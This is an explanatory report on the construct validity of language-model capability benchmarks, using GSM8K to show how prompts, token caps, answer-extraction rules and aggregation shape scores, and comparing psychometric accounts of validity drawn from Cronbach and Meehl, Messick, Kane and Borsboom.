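# Construct validity of AI capability benchmarks, and how they differ from tests of presentation and formatting

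## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. A capability benchmark is one whose score people read as evidence of an ability, such as reasoning or coding. Nobody can observe such an ability directly. Evaluators can only score a model's outputs, so the score is only as informative as the argument that connects it to the ability. Psychologists faced this problem long ago in personality testing, and the terms for it come from them. The construct is the ability or property that a test's makers want to measure, and construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct.

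Many decisions depend on these scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes product teams that use their own evaluations to decide within days whether to switch to a new model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance from nine countries and the EU, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate their validity. A buyer who misreads a score may pay for the wrong model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, also warns of misdirected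 research and of policy made without solid evidence.

### Construct, task, metric and claim

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems written by people. A little over a thousand are for testing models, and the rest are for training them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

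The language models of 2021 could not do this. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results and guessed that a model trained in the ordinary way on their data would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to solve 80% of the test problems. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured 93% for a model with about 8 billion parameters. GSM8K no longer separates strong models from one another, but it is simple enough to examine part by part.

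Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into four parts and use GSM8K as their example. The construct, which they call the phenomenon, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short free-response questions drawn from grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the model's final answer matches the stored one. The claim is what someone asserts about the model based on its score.

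Each step from one part to the next is an inference that can fail. Exact match checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches 6 cookies through faulty reasoning gets the same credit as one that reasons correctly. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer this way. The same score can also be used to support broader or narrower claims. The *GSM8K* page in the research group Epoch AI's benchmark listings describes the focus as multi-step *arithmetic* reasoning, which is much narrower than mathematical reasoning. A score of 93% on problems about cookies and milk is better evidence of arithmetic reasoning than of mathematical reasoning in general.

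### The score as the output of a pipeline

The four parts describe a benchmark on paper. To get a number, somebody has to run it. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the whole procedure as a chain of functions, each of which takes the previous one's output:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula is applied from the inside out. D is the dataset, which contains the items and their stored answers. P is the prompt specification, which turns each item into the text the model receives, including instructions, worked examples and requirements for the answer's format. I is inference, in which the model m generates a response under particular settings, such as a length limit. E is extraction and scoring, which finds an answer in the response and marks it. A is aggregation, which combines the marks into the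 score S.

Only m on the right-hand side stands for the model. The other five letters stand for things the evaluator chose or left at the software's defaults. Changing any of them can change S even when the model stays the same.

### One problem, stage by stage

The documentation for *GSM8K* in Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluation code that the UK government hosts, illustrates the prompt with a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to work out how much she makes a day, which is $18 for the nine remaining eggs. A model that solves the problem correctly can still score zero on it, and this could happen at several points.

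A benchmark score depends first on the dataset. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of their problems contain errors serious enough to break them. In a test set of 1,319 problems, that could mean up to 26 broken problems. These hardly mattered when models failed most of the set, but they matter more when models pass nearly all of it.

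The score also depends on the prompt. The Inspect Evals version instructs the model to reason step by step and finish with a line of the form `ANSWER: $ANSWER`. The dollar sign is programmers' notation marking the second word as a placeholder for the solution, but because this problem is about dollars, a model might understandably write `ANSWER: $18`. By default, the code also supplies ten worked examples. The order of such examples can change the score. Verma gave a model the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

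At the inference stage, the usual danger is a limit on response length. Evaluation software caps the number of tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, that a response may contain. Writing out the steps helps models get the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer with no working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But those steps count toward the cap. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the full GSM8K test set with different caps. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. At 256 tokens the cap cut off 59.2% of the responses and the score was 51.55%. At eight tokens it was 0.08%, or one problem out of 1,319. A response to the Janet problem that stops after "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" gets the same score as gibberish, even though its working so far is correct and leads toward the answer, 18.

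If the response does finish, an extraction rule must find the answer, 18, in a paragraph containing several other numbers. The lm-evaluation-harness, a public toolkit for running benchmarks, has two such rules for GSM8K. The strict one accepts a number directly after the marker `####`, and the flexible one takes the last number in the text. Here are five ways a model might end a correct solution to Janet's problem, and what each rule extracts.

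| End of the response | Strict rule | Last-number rule |
|---|---|---|
| `#### 18` | 18, correct | 18, correct |
| `#### $18` | no answer, wrong | 18, correct |
| `#### 18`, then `Confidence: 95%` | 18, correct | 95, wrong |
| `She makes $18 every day.` | no answer, wrong | 18, correct |
| `She makes $18 by selling 9 eggs at $2 each.` | no answer, wrong | 2, wrong |

The endings are invented, but the dollar sign and the confidence line come from real outputs. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on speeding up models by skipping some layers, reports that the strict rule found no valid answer in `#### $21`, and that the flexible rule extracted 95 from a response whose marked answer was 594. The layer-skipping model sometimes added a line about its confidence. The original model never did, but the strict rule failed on a fifth of its responses. As a result, the faster model scored 5.53 points below the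 original under the flexible rule and 5.31 points above it under the strict rule. An engineer deciding whether the speed-up was worth the lost accuracy would have reached opposite conclusions from two settings in the same toolkit.

Verma isolated this stage by generating one set of GSM8K responses and scoring it with three different rules. A rule that took the last number gave 90.37%, and a strict marker rule gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases like "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often picked up numbers from the middle of the working.

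A more careful rule can prevent much of this trouble. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes one that looks in turn for the `####` marker, a number in a box (the typeset frame that many models put around a final answer), the words "the answer is", and finally the last number standing alone. It left fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K responses without an answer. But a rule that falls back on the last number will nearly always return something, even when it isn't the answer the model gave. In the last row of the table, it would return 2. Only a comparison with hand-labelled responses can show whether the rule finds the answers the model gave.

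Extraction errors also affect some models more than others. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) used 500 multiple-choice science questions to compare a model before and after further training. The model's score rose 30.6 points under a rule that accepted only boxed answers, but only 9.8 points on the same outputs under a rule that also accepted answers stated in plain text. Before the further training, the model had often written the right letter without boxing it.

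The last step is aggregation. For GSM8K, the score is accuracy, the share of problems marked correct, which doesn't distinguish answers marked wrong for bad arithmetic from those marked wrong for a dollar sign. Even a plain average requires a decision about how to count responses with no readable answer. Lyu counts them as wrong, on the grounds that an extractor free to drop items could raise its accuracy by dropping the hard ones. When a model attempts each problem several times, a bigger choice is whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. If a model solves a given problem three times in four and gets three attempts, its probability of passing is about 98% under the first rule and 42% under the second. Anthropic recommends the first rule for tools where a single success is all that matters and the second for products whose users expect the same result every time. The two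 rules measure different things, but scores from both can appear in a table under the same benchmark name.

### When there is no single string to match

Exact match suits problems with one short answer, and Bean and colleagues found it in at least part of 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it can reject correct answers that are written differently from the expected one. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. One fault in the benchmark was that its grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and some unclear tasks and ran the model in less restrictive software. The two scores alone do not show how much of the 53-point gain came from the grading fixes.

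Coding benchmarks usually run the model's program against a set of tests instead of comparing its answer with a stored one. These tests can also be too strict and reject working code, even though the layout of code doesn't affect whether it works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a benchmark built from real software bugs. The audit covered the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of those, the tests rejected working code. The tests are therefore faulty in at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, is broken. Some of its tests require details that the problem never mentions, which can make scores too low, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which can make scores too high.

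For essays, summaries and other open-ended work, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output against written criteria. Bean and colleagues found judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, all from papers published by 2024, and the share has probably grown since. A judge can recognize that `$18` and "eighteen dollars" are the same answer, but it costs more than a string comparison, may not give the same verdict twice, and needs its grades checked against human ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading of any kind tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know.

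### Content and form

Any score from such a pipeline raises the questions of whether it reflects the construct and whether a given check within the benchmark tests the content of an output or only its form.

The second is usually easy to settle for a single check. If only the 18 in a correct response to Janet's problem is changed to 27, the response still passes a check that the last line begins with `ANSWER:` but fails a check that the number equals 18. The field has no settled name for checks of the first kind. This report calls them *presentation tests*, meaning tests whose result depends only on the form of the output, such as whether it parses as valid data, renders on a screen, or has the layout specified in the instructions. *Format compliance* means producing output in the required form.

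Exact match on GSM8K tests both content and presentation, because a response counts only if its answer is correct and the extraction rule can read it. The score is the share of problems the model solves multiplied by the share of those correct answers that the rule can read. For example, two models might each solve 95% of the problems, but one always follows the format, while the other puts a dollar sign where the rule can't handle it in one response out of five, on hard and easy problems alike. They would score 95% and 76%. If those scores are taken as measures of mathematical reasoning, they show a 19-point gap between two models that reason equally well. The 76% is still relevant to a company that plans to feed the answers straight into a billing program that can't handle the dollar signs either.

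## Three accounts of construct validity

As the billing example shows, we can't call a score valid until we have said what it means. Psychologists have long disagreed about how to justify such an interpretation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three most influential accounts. The network account treats a construct as a position in a theory, and the causal account treats it as something real inside the test-taker. The argument account examines the conclusions people draw from scores and mostly leaves aside the question of what a construct is.

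In Verma's runs, Qwen3-8B solved 93% of GSM8K's problems. To compare the three accounts, suppose someone concludes from this score that the model reasons.

### A position in a network

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses qualities that have no agreed measure. An employer who hires people by how well they handle blocks can check the test by comparing their scores with their later work. A psychologist can't check a test of proneness to anxiety this way, because any other measure of it is as open to doubt as the test. Benchmarks of reasoning in language models have the same problem.

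Their answer starts from how scientific terms get their meaning. They argue that a scientist explains what a thing is by stating the laws it takes part in. They call a system of such laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The laws can connect observable quantities with one another, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs. They can be merely statistical tendencies, but at least some must involve observables, or no result could count against the theory. For example, physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in quite different ways, but they call both "temperature" because the theory ties both procedures to one quantity.

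Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is an imaginary test, X. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation, and 0 is none.) That result alone only justifies using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to rival interpretations, such as that X measures academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with social class and career aims, so these results make that interpretation less plausible.

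On this account, someone defending the claim about Qwen3-8B would first write down what else should be true of models that reason. Presumably they also do well on logic puzzles and planning problems, and still get the right answer when a problem about cookies is changed to one about bricks. Their scores should depend little on how they lay out an answer. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false. Testing most of them takes scores from many models, so one model's 93% can't establish whether the claim is true, even if repeated runs give the same score.

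People can also disagree about the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Likewise, someone who thinks reasoning means valid intermediate steps won't accept a score based only on final answers, while someone who cares only about reliable solutions may.

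Experiments can also provide evidence about construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the point that a test measures something real if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves only their test-taking. Lyu's boxed answers resemble the second case, since much of what the model gained from further training was the habit of boxing.

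Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose creativity is independent of knowledge in theory, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (the part that isn't random noise) is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory measure of creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, which puts that share between 36% and 84%.

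Applying the same calculation to a reasoning benchmark and a test of format compliance would assume that the two qualities are independent across language models, and they may well not be. If larger models tend to be better at both, the tests will correlate even when format has no effect on the reasoning score.

### An argument from score to decision

Messick argued in *Validity* (1987) that construct validity is the only type of validity and that establishing it takes several lines of evidence. He restated this account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), where he wrote that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. The same GSM8K results can therefore support a valid conclusion about arithmetic and an invalid one about mathematics.

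Cronbach and Meehl had already said that researchers validate a principle for making inferences, not a test. Messick extends validity to the actions people take based on scores and to their social consequences. He counts harm against a test's validity only if it occurs because the test measures the wrong thing, and he regards harm that follows from an accurate score as a problem of social policy. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that one word now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it. The objection matters for benchmarks because an evaluator who calls both questions "validity" may answer one and think the other is settled. For example, evidence that GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning doesn't establish whether a bank should buy a model tested on it.

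Michael Kane, who refined Messick's account, keeps them apart by having the evaluator write out every inference in the chain from a test-taker's answers to the final decision, then look for evidence on each. The chain for the 93% follows.

| Inference | What it asserts here | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to the observed score | The marks record which problems the model solved | Wrong stored answers, responses cut off by a token cap, an extraction rule that picks up the wrong number |
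| Generalization: from the observed score to all similar items | The model would solve about 93% of other problems of this kind | Too few problems, an unrepresentative selection, problems that the model met in training |
| Extrapolation: from similar items to the capability | A model that solves such problems can reason | Kinds of reasoning that the problems never call for, or routes to the answer that involve no reasoning |
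| Decision: from the capability to an action | A model that reasons this well suits the job | A job that depends on something else, costly errors, a cheaper model that would do |

Each step needs different evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing with simulations, lists studies of item wording and scoring options for the scoring step. For generalization it lists the sampling plan, the number of items and their consistency with one another, and for extrapolation it lists the authenticity of the test setting. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a failure at another, so even a perfect rule for extracting answers can't fix a benchmark whose problems leave out most of the construct.

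Generalization is narrower than it may sound. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, explains that the target of generalization, which Kane calls the "universe of generalisation", is the set of tasks that an exam could reasonably have contained, given its syllabus. GSM8K has no syllabus, but its makers' description of the problems can stand in for one. If its 1,319 test problems were a random draw from that universe, a score of 93% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way at the 95% confidence level. With 50 problems, the margin would be about 7 points.

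That margin accounts only for luck. It doesn't account for a model having seen the test problems in training, or for its success depending on details that shouldn't matter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. If a model has that weakness, its score doesn't show that it can solve grade-school problems in general, let alone reason.

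The claim that the model reasons depends mostly on extrapolation. An evaluator would need to show that GSM8K problems require reasoning, that the model isn't solving them some other way, and that its success carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

### A cause inside the test-taker

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity much more simply. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because heat exists and makes mercury expand. Borsboom and colleagues therefore argue that validation research should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

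On this account, the claim about Qwen3-8B is true only if reasoning ability exists as something inside the model, and having more of it causes models to score higher. The natural evidence would be an intervention in which researchers find the mechanism behind that ability, weaken it, and see the GSM8K score fall while scores on, say, spelling stay the same. Correlations with other benchmarks, however strong, would not be enough.

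Evaluators can use the causal account without meeting that standard, because it is easier to show that something else causes a difference in scores. With Verma's token caps, for example, a large difference between two laboratories' scores for the same model could come from their settings alone. An evaluator can run such experiments without a theory of what reasoning is.

### Two threats and five kinds of evidence

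Messick describes two ways a score can fail to mean what people take it to mean, and thinks both occur in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. GSM8K has this problem when someone reads it as a test of mathematical reasoning, because it has no proof problems. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when a test measures more than the construct, so scores differ because of something other than the construct. The dollar signs in the billing example cause this. If a format lowered every model's score by the same number of points, the differences between models would stay the same, but formats rarely affect all models equally.

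The irrelevant part can raise or lower scores. Difficult wording in a test of subject knowledge lowers the scores of poor readers who know the subject. In a reading test, a passage that some readers already know well raises their scores, and a language model trained on a benchmark's items has the same advantage. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of how well people interpret data that had a problem similar to those in scoring language models. The test did measure reasoning skills, but its scores also depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item said.

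Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", the US mathematics teachers' council's term for a broader construct that includes communication. Format compliance is likewise relevant to some constructs and not others, so the billing company can use a score that misleads someone comparing mathematical reasoning.

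One kind of evidence about construct validity is *face validity*, which a test has if it looks like a measure of the construct to someone reading it. GSM8K, for example, looks like a test of mathematics. Face validity is weak evidence in either direction, as Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer shows. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness. People first trusted it because it agreed with their sense of touch, and it later became the standard because it was much more consistent than touch.

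*Content validity* means that the items are a fair sample of everything the tester cares about. To establish it, the tester defines that whole range and samples from it systematically. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts performance on something outside the test. For example, a test of handling blocks might be used to predict people's later work, even though the tester may have no interest in blocks.

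The remaining two kinds concern agreement between tests. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same construct rank test-takers similarly, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same one. If GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning, it should agree more closely with another set of arithmetic problems than with a vocabulary test. The network account relies heavily on this kind of evidence.

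### Freiesleben's argument for the network account

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, gives a five-premise argument that researchers who attribute capabilities to language models should adopt the network account.

1. People who hear that a model reasons understand the word as they would if it described a person. They expect broad skill and related abilities such as a good memory, so whoever uses the word needs evidence that supports that reading.
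2. The main candidates for a standard of evidence are the causal, argument and network accounts.
3. The causal account demands too much. Nobody has shown that a language model possesses reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it.
4. The argument account provides too little. It directs evaluators to justify the step from score to reasoning, but it has little to say about what reasoning is.
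5. The network account gives the word a meaning, through its relations to other constructs, without asserting that the construct exists. It also produces predictions that benchmark data can contradict.

Freiesleben argues that a defender of the causal account can't avoid the third premise by restricting capability words to humans. People use these words for models because they help describe and predict what the models do, and that usefulness doesn't depend on metaphysics. Equating a model's capability with its behavior doesn't work either, because it leaves nothing to act as the cause, since a model's behavior on reasoning tasks doesn't cause its behavior on tasks about other people's beliefs. That leaves only a pattern of associations, which is what the network account started with.

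The fourth premise relies on Kane, who held that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them. His view makes the premise credible but weakens the case for choosing between the accounts. If Kane's chain needs a network at the extrapolation step, an evaluator can use both, and Freiesleben mentions proposals to treat all three accounts as complementary. The premises support the narrower conclusion that anyone who claims a model reasons has to say how reasoning relates to other things before Kane's chain can hold. Freiesleben would bring in the argument account later, once attention shifts to the legal and ethical implications of scores. But buyers and regulators already act on benchmark scores, so evaluators need to address the decision step now.

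In *Position*, a paper on AI evaluation, Jo and Wilson (2026) reach a similar view from statistics. They argue that a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what being capable means. Even a plain average relies on such a theory, because it treats every item as equally informative. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers, relies on another. Under IRT, two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they failed different items. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state which theory they are using, though they don't think any one theory is best.

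### Building a benchmark from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

For reasoning, Freiesleben proposes borrowing a network from psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or searching for a plan several steps long. The middle layer contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top layer is a single general factor, which accounts for why people who do well in one capability tend to do well in the others. Many psychologists accept this factor as a good summary of the correlations but do not agree on whether it is real.

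The designers write down the network before they start on the benchmark, then build a test for each narrow task. For sequences, one item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct continuation. They check that the items represent the task and that the models haven't trained on those items. Scores on two independently built tests of the same task should correlate strongly. If anyone plans to use the scores to choose a model for real work, the scores should also predict how well the model does that work.

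A weighted average of the task scores gives a model's score for reasoning. The designers then compare the reasoning scores of every model on a leaderboard with the network's predictions. In Freiesleben's illustration, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores.

By this standard, the 93% is far from showing that Qwen3-8B reasons. GSM8K would be at most one of several tasks in a measure of reasoning, since it doesn't test syllogisms or planning. Until someone adds those tasks and compares the combined score with scores for other capabilities, there is no measure of reasoning that the claim could refer to.

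The data may also contradict the theory. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory would not predict. The tests could be bad or the network could be wrong, and the mismatch doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl add a third possibility, that the study was badly run.

Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. The extraction failures on GSM8K make that advice sensible, but if evaluators always followed it, no result could count against the theory. Cronbach and Meehl decide whether to suspect the test or the theory by how much earlier evidence supports each, and they require new data after a change to either. Without that requirement, an evaluator could keep adjusting the network until it fitted the existing scores.

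### A theory made for humans

The most obvious objection is that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, and abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in a language model. Freiesleben concedes this but replies that a mature theory is a better starting point than none. Using this theory also keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to how readers will understand the word, and researchers can revise the network as they get new results.

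The two halves of that reply are in tension. Cronbach and Meehl point out that changing a network redefines the construct. If researchers drop the link between reasoning and working memory because models don't show it, "reasoning" no longer means what it means for people. The first premise of Freiesleben's own argument then applies again, because readers will still understand the word in its human sense. A revised network can be good science, but it would be more honest to give the result a different name, or at least to say which of the usual expectations no longer hold.

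Jo and Wilson raise a problem that goes deeper than the choice of abilities. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of human testing, writes an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

People make slips, and over enough items the slips cancel out. Language models also make errors that follow a pattern. Their performance shifts with the wording and format of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. For an item *i*, Jo and Wilson add terms for these influences, of which the effect of the item's wording, *s*(*xᵢ*), is one:

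φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*xᵢ*) + … + εᵢ

The new terms need not cancel out, because a benchmark normally contains each question in a single phrasing, and whatever that phrasing adds or subtracts stays in the score. This matters for a network because its evidence is largely correlations. If all the tests in a battery require the same answer format, models that handle that format badly will score badly on every test, and the scores will correlate because of the format rather than reasoning ability.

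### Whether interpretability could rescue the causal account

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal parts produce its outputs. If they found the mechanism behind reasoning, the third premise would no longer hold, and evaluators could test the claim about Qwen3-8B as Borsboom and colleagues recommend. Freiesleben replies that the successes so far concern much narrower things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the way models add numbers.

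The work on addition is relevant to GSM8K, but it covers only part of what each problem requires. In the problem about Janet's ducks, the model also has to work out that it should subtract the eggs she eats and bakes with from the total before the sale. To support a causal claim about reasoning, researchers would need to find components that, when weakened, hurt performance on word problems, syllogisms and planning together but leave factual recall intact. They might never find them even if models do reason, since the ability could be spread across components that also do other things. The lack of such a finding therefore isn't evidence that the capability is absent, but it is a good reason not to make the causal account a condition for every capability claim.

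### Whether a network can pin down a construct

Borsboom and colleagues also attack the network account directly, writing in a passage Freiesleben quotes that "few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology can be unambiguously identified" by their place in a network. The network in the illustration above, for example, relates reasoning positively to working memory and not at all to emotional intelligence. Suppose the reasoning and working-memory tests both require answers in strict JSON, a data format that programs can read, while the emotional-intelligence test accepts free text. Skill at writing JSON could then produce the same pattern, and we couldn't use the data to distinguish it from reasoning.

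Freiesleben answers that this problem comes from thin networks. Psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, whereas running one more benchmark on a set of language models is easy, so networks for models can be far richer. Psychology's record suggests that the trouble has come partly from researchers' practice. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

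But more benchmarks help only if they add new information. Kearns found that when researchers apply statistical models of human abilities to language-model scores, the resulting "capabilities" are often proxies for model size. A hundred benchmarks whose scores all rise with model size would add many connections to a network without separating reasoning from other things large models do well.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that correlations, however strong, are never enough to establish validity. Freiesleben accepts that a good fit doesn't prove a cause. But a real capability behind the scores should produce systematic correlations among them, so failing the network test also counts against a claim on the causal account. Passing is stronger evidence when the network includes predictions that distinguish reasoning from rival explanations. One such prediction is that models keep their ranking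 when the same problems require a different answer format, which would fail if the scores reflected skill at JSON.

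## Whether a benchmark defines its construct and covers it

An evaluator can check a benchmark's content validity using only its items and its makers' definition of the construct, whereas checking the benchmark against a nomological network requires scores from many other tests. Some constructs may be impossible to sample fairly with any set of items. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued this about general abilities such as "visual understanding" and "language understanding" in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

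Raji and colleagues took their title from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They think treating a benchmark as a measure of general ability is like claiming that a museum contains everything, because every dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances in which people made it.

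Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a group of English-language tasks. GLUE's makers informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals, and cut them to eight or nine tasks, mainly for practical reasons such as licensing. The final tasks don't cover pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence means. ImageNet's makers took their categories from an English word database designed for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China.

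Raji and colleagues call such collections of tasks "samples of convenience". They would expect the makers of a real test of a cognitive ability to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. Benchmark makers could do this. Freiesleben's plan to derive tasks from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is one attempt. But Raji and colleagues deny that a better or bigger collection would solve the problem.

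A benchmark's finite size does not by itself prevent it from representing a much larger construct. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by questioning a thousand, because they know who the voters are and can pick among them at random. Nobody can list everything that a person who understands English can do, so nobody can draw a fair sample from it or work out how much GLUE leaves out. The argument that a benchmark cannot cover its construct is therefore weaker when the construct is narrower. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks", and a test of grade-school arithmetic comes close to that. But its makers can still pick items for convenience, and the argument applies in full once someone presents the score as a measure of reasoning in general.

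### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues' review of benchmark papers gives a better sense of how common these problems are than two famous cases can. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522, and human reviewers kept 445. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

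The team reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers twice to find out how much the answers depended on the reviewer. Agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, so the percentages below are less exact than their decimals suggest. The imprecision probably matters most for questions of judgment, such as whether a definition is contested.

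| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Took items only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
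| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |

The figure in the first row is less favorable than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions that authors gave were for phenomena that people define in conflicting ways or that have no clear definition, such as "harmlessness". If we add the papers with no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks have a contested definition or none. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, also interpret the review as showing that this is true of more than half.

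Benchmark makers who state a disputed definition deserve less blame than those who state none. Branford and Kraft point out that a software engineer may care about a model's mathematical ability because an application needs accurate answers, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. Readers can at least see what they are disagreeing with when the makers state which meaning they chose. Without a definition, nobody can judge whether the items are a fair sample, because we don't know what they are meant to represent.

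How much the shortage of real-world tasks matters depends on the claim being made. Invented problems are fine for testing arithmetic, but they are weaker evidence that a model can do somebody's job. In the review, 28.5% of the benchmarks use only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Few use a complete real-world task, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain language.

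The sampling figures support the complaint about convenience. Besides the 12.3% in the table, another 27.0% of benchmarks drew partly on data that was easy to get. Authors also reused items from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases, which can give the new benchmark the same gaps as the old one. The 53.4% figure for benchmarks with evidence of validity is generous, since it includes those whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

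Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review of conference papers may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review or that appear in specialist venues. For example, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified itself, and developers routinely reported scores on it for a while. The review also gives equal weight to a benchmark that nobody ran after publication and one that every developer quotes. Its percentages therefore describe how researchers write benchmark papers, and the benchmarks that buyers hear about could be better or worse on average.

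### Exam problems for people without calculators

A good human exam can be a poor sample of the ability an AI benchmark is meant to measure. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students three hours to answer 15 questions. The Mathematical Association of America, which organizes it, bans calculators and makes every answer a whole number from 0 to 999. The exam is attractive as an AI benchmark because such answers are easy to score by exact match.

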